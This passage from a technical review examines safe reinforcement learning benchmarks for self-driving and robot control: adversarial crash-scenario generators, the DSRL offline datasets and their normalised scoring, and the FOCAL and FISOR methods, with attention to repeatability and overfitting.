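A more general objection is that some generated crashes are impossible in real traffic or unavoidable for any driver. A car at 15 metres per second needs about 14 metres to stop with hard braking. If an opponent swerves to a halt 10 metres ahead and there is no room to steer around it, even a perfect policy will crash. Including many such scenarios raises every policy's crash rate and makes differences in skill harder to see. Training on them can also make a car too cautious in ordinary traffic, which may be why the cars trained on rule-based attacks completed less of their routes.

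Xu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial generators sometimes break traffic rules and physical laws, so they included generators with constraints. Before selection, the generator with explicit constraints still caused crashes in 73 per cent of its scenarios, more than any other generator. However, obeying traffic rules does not make a crash avoidable, and SafeBench's selection favours unavoidable crashes because they defeat every algorithm.

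CAT considers how probable the opponent's path is, but this is only a partial safeguard against unrealistic behaviour. If only one of the 32 paths leads to a collision, the generator chooses it, however improbable it is. The network also predicts the paths from the first second of the scene, so they don't reflect that a real driver who saw a crash coming would usually brake. CAT's opponent is a form of replay, because once the episode starts it follows the chosen path whatever the tested car does.

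The training results are a better defence. Crashes under attack fell from 43 to 28 per cent, so at least some of the attacks were probably avoidable. The improvement also carried over to replayed traffic. But CAT's selection formula doesn't check whether the tested car could have escaped, so the remaining 28 per cent may include crashes that no policy could prevent.

A tester could check whether the crash is avoidable by searching for a sequence of steering and braking that prevents it, and discard the scenario if there is none. The search takes a lot of computation, and a manoeuvre found with full knowledge of the opponent's path may be impossible for a car that can only react to what it observes.

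Choosing difficult recordings instead of generating attacks avoids most of the problem, because a human driver got through each recorded scene. Distelzweig and colleagues selected their 1,000 interactive scenes this way, using measures such as the number of crossing paths and the time spent within three seconds of a collision. PDM-Closed scored 24 on these scenes in IDM traffic, compared with 64 on randomly chosen ones. However, such recordings contain few of the extreme situations a generator can create.

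### Repeatability and frozen scenarios

Attacks that adapt to the tested policy make scores harder to compare. In CAT's attack test, the generator ran separately against each policy, so the crash rates of 43 and 28 per cent come from different sets of attacks. The choice of generator affects crash rates even more. The same pre-trained policy crashed in 19 per cent of scenes under one generator's attacks, 66 per cent under another's and 69 per cent under CAT's. A crash rate under attack therefore means little without the generator, its settings and the number of practice runs it had against the policy.

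SafeBench freezes its generated scenarios, which allows the same exact comparisons as BARN's fixed list of courses. Reactive traffic can be frozen more loosely by fixing the traffic model, its settings and its random numbers. The same policy then gets the same score each time, but different policies still meet different traffic, as they do on MetaDrive's generated roads.

A frozen attack is less effective against a policy that drives differently from the one it targeted. If a generator times a cut-in for a car that reaches the junction after four seconds, the cut-in may happen too early to endanger a slower car. CAT's training comparison points to the same weakness, since attacks prepared in advance against the recorded driver improved safety much less than attacks updated for the current policy. Developers can also gradually tune their methods to a frozen set, as they can with BARN's courses.

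A benchmark can reduce both problems by keeping a fixed, version-numbered set of scenarios for comparisons and also searching for failures of each new policy that the set misses. Maintainers can add the scenarios that cause those failures to the next version, but they then have to rerun older policies on it.

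## Benchmarks built on fixed datasets

Most of the policies described so far learned by acting, and many caused collisions or entered hazard zones during training. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road. Offline training avoids the problem because the agent learns from a stored dataset of other drivers' behaviour and does not act until training is over.

With a fixed dataset, all methods also learn from the same recorded steps. When methods learn by acting instead, each collects its own experience, so one can fall behind because it explored badly or had bad luck early on.

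An agent trained offline can't test its predictions by acting. Suppose the recorded cars passed parked lorries at distances of one or two metres, but never at 20 centimetres. The critic, the network that predicts future return or cost, may wrongly predict that passing at 20 centimetres is safe and saves time. A car that learned by acting would try it, hit a lorry and correct the prediction. Offline, the error goes uncorrected, and the policy learns to choose the dangerous gap because the critic rates it highly. Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the actions in the data.

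### The DSRL datasets

The standard collection is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their peer-reviewed version (2024) has the same title and average scores. DSRL comes with two libraries: FSRL, which trains the agents that collect the data, and OSRL, which contains the offline methods.

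The 38 datasets hold about 75,000 episodes. Twenty-one come from Safety-Gymnasium (16 navigation tasks and five with a speed limit), eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine from MetaDrive. For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained policies with constrained methods such as CPO, FOCOPS and several Lagrangian ones, and gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training. They kept the policies fairly random to vary the episodes. They then merged the episodes and thinned out those with nearly the same return and cost, so that the data would cover a wide range of both.

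Each of the nine driving datasets pairs one of three levels of road difficulty (easy, medium or hard) with one of three traffic densities (sparse, mean or dense), and contains 1,000 episodes. The recorded cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that made some more aggressive than others. Cost covers collisions, leaving the road and speeding. MetaDrive's usual cost doesn't include speeding, so DSRL's driving costs are not comparable with those in the earlier sections.

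### Scoring

DSRL tests each trained policy in the original simulator and rescales its results:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}$$

$R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average return and cost per episode, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. If the limit is zero, a small constant added to the numerator and denominator of the second fraction prevents division by zero. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1.

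Liu and colleagues used three limits per task, which were 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites. They trained with three seeds for each limit and tested each trained policy on 20 episodes, so every published score is an average over 180 episodes.

Suppose the returns recorded for a driving task range from 20 to 420, and a policy averages a return of 260 and a cost of 15. Its normalised return is (260 − 20)/(420 − 20) = 0.6. Its normalised cost is 1.5 at a cost limit of 10, 0.75 at 20 and 0.375 at 40. The average of the three is 0.875, which is below 1, so the policy counts as safe even though its cost exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

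In the published results, for example, behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores the cost limit, has a normalised cost of 0.95 on PointGoal1. If its policies behaved the same way in all three evaluations, they had a cost of about 33 per episode, well above the lowest limit of 20.

### The first comparison

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods:

- BC-All is behaviour cloning on the whole dataset, and BC-Safe copies only episodes that met the cost limit.
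- BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to two offline learners that restrict the policy to actions resembling those in the data.
- CPQ trains a critic that treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and penalises them.
- COptiDICE estimates how often a better policy would visit each recorded situation, and gives the recorded steps more or less weight accordingly.
- The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts the next action from a sequence of recent steps. Its input also includes a target return and a target cost, so a user can change the cost limit without retraining it.

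The table counts the tasks on which each method's normalised cost was below 1. The last column gives each method's average return on the driving tasks.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Return, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| BC-Safe | 17 | 6 | 8 | 0.18 |
| CDT | 9 | 5 | 7 | 0.42 |
| BCQ-Lag | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| BEAR-Lag | 4 | 1 | 9 | 0.02 |
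| CPQ | 7 | 4 | 9 | −0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.58 |

BC-Safe, one of the two simplest methods, was safe on 31 of the 38 tasks, more than any other method. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was safe on all of them, but their detailed results include seven exceptions. It drove poorly, with less than half of CDT's return on the MetaDrive tasks. CPQ and BEAR-Lag were safe on all nine driving tasks, but their returns were near zero, about as low as the worst recorded episode, so their cars probably hardly moved.

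CDT combined safety and return best on the driving tasks. It was also safe on all five speed-limit tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, but on only four of the 16 navigation tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that chance matters much more in navigation. A reckless robot sometimes starts in a room with a clear path to the goal, and its episode enters the dataset with a high return and no cost. CDT is probably more vulnerable to such lucky episodes than BC-Safe, because a user asks it for both a high return and a low cost, and these are the episodes that had both.

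The Lagrangian methods perform poorly for a different reason. A multiplier normally responds to measured cost, but an offline learner has only its critic's prediction. If the limit is 20, the true cost is 40 and the critic predicts 15, the multiplier falls to zero and the policy stays unsafe. If the critic overestimates the cost, the policy becomes too cautious. Liu and colleagues consider these errors the main difficulty for offline methods that rely on critics, since a small error matters more when it moves a policy across a limit.

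They also altered the datasets to test how much the results depend on them. With more episodes, most methods became safer, while CDT performed well even with few. When they removed the most rewarding of the low-cost episodes, the remaining data made it seem that a high return required risky driving, and costs rose in the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. They also relabelled up to 10 per cent of high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward, which made CPQ perform much worse in Safety-Gymnasium. A method's score therefore depends on which episodes the data collectors kept as well as on how the method learns.

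### A new method on the same data

Researchers still use these datasets. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called FOCAL and tested it on 26 of the 38 tasks. The tests left out every task with the Point robot, as well as the Circle and Push tasks with Safety-Gymnasium's Car.

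#### How FOCAL works

In FOCAL, a state is feasible if some way of acting from there would avoid every future violation. The set of feasible states is much like the largest safe set in Oh and colleagues' work on safety filters. A network called the hazard critic learns from the data to estimate whether a state is feasible. Each recorded state has a value of −1 if it had no cost and 25 if it had one. The critic predicts the highest value the agent will reach after a given action if it then acts as safely as the data allow. A prediction above zero indicates a future violation.

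The policy then learns to reproduce the recorded actions with small improvements. For a recorded action $a$ in state $s$, it minimises

$$\ell(\hat a) = \begin{cases} \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 - \lambda_r\,\hat Q_r(s,\hat a) & \text{if the state and action look feasible} \\ \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda_h\,\hat Q_h(s,\hat a) & \text{if neither does} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat a$ is the policy's own action, $\hat Q_r$ is the predicted return and $\hat Q_h$ is the predicted hazard. The first term keeps the policy close to the data, which is the behaviour regularisation of the title. The weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ determine how far the policy may move away from the data to gain return or reduce the hazard. Suppose the recorded driving command is 0.2, the predicted return rises by 0.4 per unit of command, and $\lambda_r$ is 0.5. The minimum is then at $0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.3$,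 a slightly faster version of what the recorded robot did. FOCAL skips steps on which the assessments of state and action disagree.

The competing method closest to FOCAL is FISOR, from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), which uses the same kind of hazard critic. FISOR copies recorded actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with the critic's score. If the critic overrates an action by three times the formula's scale setting, the weight is about 20 times too large. Programmers cap the weights to limit this error, but then all actions at the cap get the same weight. FOCAL's formula has no exponential, so the critic's errors affect it less.

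To act, the trained policy generates 16 candidate actions, discards those the hazard critic rates as unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted return. If none is rated safe, it takes the least hazardous. The candidates also vary less when danger is near. On the easier Goal task with the Car robot, adjusting the variation this way gave a normalised cost of 0.80, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 for three fixed amounts of variation.

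#### Scores

Keswani and colleagues used one strict cost limit per suite, 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two, with three training seeds and 20 test episodes each. LSPC, like FISOR, uses exponential weights. The last three columns show average normalised return and cost.

| Method | Safe tasks out of 26 | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0 | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 |
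| CDT | 10 | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 0.52, 12.58 | 0.71, 10.63 | 0.59, 7.48 |
| CPQ | 12 | 0.05, 11.51 | 0.32, 5.28 | −0.06, 0.24 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.32, 6.96 | 0.55, 7.64 | 0.63, 10.26 |
| LSPC | 15 | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |

Only FISOR and FOCAL were safe on every task. FOCAL had a higher return than FISOR on 14 of the 17 robot tasks, but on only two of the nine driving tasks. Across the driving tasks, FOCAL had about the same return as FISOR and nearly three times the cost, so the results give no safety reason to prefer it for a car. LSPC had a higher return than FOCAL on four of the five speed-limit tasks while staying within the limit.

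Once trained, FOCAL runs much faster than FISOR. On one walking task, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, which builds each action in several rounds.

Keswani and colleagues checked the hazard critic on three tasks that had violations. Of the steps that were followed by a violation later in the episode, the critic had approved the action at 12.5 to 25.7 per cent, depending on the task. Keswani and colleagues therefore claim no safety guarantee for individual steps.

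#### Comparison with the 2023 results

The two sets of costs are on different scales because the later study divides by stricter limits. They can still be converted for a method whose training does not use the limit, such as FOCAL. Its normalised costs would be about 0.29 times as large under the 2023 limits.

FOCAL's returns can therefore be compared with those of BC-Safe, the safest method in the 2023 study, which Keswani and colleagues did not include. FOCAL earned more on 19 of the 26 tasks, including all nine driving tasks, which is good evidence of progress over copying safe episodes. FOCAL compares less well with CDT, which averaged 0.42 on the driving tasks in 2023 with an average cost within that study's limits, while FOCAL averaged 0.35. Under the strict limits of 2026, CDT's return fell to 0.25 and its average cost was too high, so FOCAL's advantage may be largest when the limit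 is tight.

BC-All also ignores the limit, which makes it a useful check on how well results repeat. Its average cost on the driving tasks, converted back to cost per episode, was about 35 in the first study and 16 in the second. Both studies used the same datasets and code library, and the returns were almost equal. Differences in settings or software versions, or chance with three seeds, could explain the gap. With a gap this large, a new method that halves a cost published in another paper is not necessarily better.

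### What a shared dataset makes easier

DSRL's main strength is that it lets researchers compare methods under controlled conditions with little computation. Training needs no simulator, and the FISOR paper reports a million training updates in about 45 minutes on one consumer graphics card. A small university group can therefore rerun every rival method, which would take much more computation if each had to collect millions of steps. Every method also learns from the same data, so none can benefit from lucky exploration. To keep comparisons controlled, Liu and colleagues made their filters deterministic, so two groups that choose the same filter settings get the same altered dataset.

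This argument holds for methods that one group trains and tests together. It is weaker for scores copied from another paper, as the behaviour-cloning figures show, because using the same dataset doesn't fix the training settings or the random test episodes. The printed margins of error are little help. For several older methods, Keswani and colleagues report different averages from the 2024 paper but the same margins to two decimals, so the margins probably don't describe the new runs.

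### Data from the benchmark's own agents

The agents that collected DSRL's data trained at many cost limits, so the datasets often contain skilled episodes with costs close to the limit used in the test. A method can do well by finding and copying these episodes. A car company that wants a driver safer than any it has recorded can't count on having such examples.

Violations are also common in the datasets. In the three speed-limit datasets that Keswani and colleagues examined, fewer than 3 per cent of episodes had none. In logs of human driving, by contrast, collisions are so rare that a hazard critic would have few to learn from.

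Keswani and colleagues tested a mild version of this by training FOCAL on only the 20 per cent of episodes with the lowest cost. It stayed within the limit on all three tasks, but its return fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on one and from 0.81 to 0.46 on another. Even these episodes had an average cost of 10 to 19, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with almost no violations in the data.

The collection process also weakens the claim that offline learning avoids unsafe exploration, because agents had to explore unsafely to produce the data. One recorded episode in a Circle task reached a cost of 400 in 500 steps. This is harmless in simulation, but a robot maker who wanted data like DSRL's would have to let real robots act unsafely thousands of times.

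### Settings chosen in the test simulator

Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by running the trained policies in the simulator and keeping the settings that did best. They say they wanted to measure what each method could achieve, and that choosing settings from data alone is an unsolved problem. Someone with only a dataset would have to test unproven policies on real roads to choose settings this way, which offline training is meant to avoid. The published scores are therefore closer to an upper estimate of what such a user would get.

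In FOCAL, Keswani and colleagues compared 1, 4, 16 and 64 proposed actions on five tasks in the simulator, chose 16, and then reported results on the same five tasks. On one of them, the return was 0.50 with a single proposal and 0.83 with 16. They used 16 for every task instead of picking the best number for each, which limits the bias from tuning and reporting on the same tasks.

### Many papers, the same 38 sets

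The same bias can build up across a field. Suppose 20 research groups each try a variation that makes no real difference, and chance moves each score by about 0.05. The best of the 20 scores will be about 0.09 too high, and that result is the most likely to be published. Later groups that build on it and test on the same tasks can repeat the mistake without cheating.

Liu and colleagues warn researchers about overfitting to their environments. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for heating and cooling control, repeats a more general warning from 2021 that progress on much-used benchmarks may not extend beyond them. It has 6,000 simulated buildings, divided into training and test sets, which makes it harder to fit a method to particular buildings.

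It is unknown how much of the progress on DSRL comes from overfitting to its datasets. Researchers could check this by using FSRL to collect new datasets with different random seeds and slightly different rooms, then rerunning the published methods with their settings unchanged. If the newer methods still outperformed the older ones, overfitting would be a minor concern.

Even with a fresh dataset, policies would still be tested in the simulator that produced the data. They face the same robots, sensors and kinds of road as the agents they learned from, so a good score is evidence that a policy can learn from records, but separate tests are needed to show whether it can cope with a new city or a real car. The tests are also short enough to miss rare failures. FOCAL had no cost on ten of the 26 tasks, but it was tested for only 60 episodes per task, and BARN has the same limitation with its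 50 courses.
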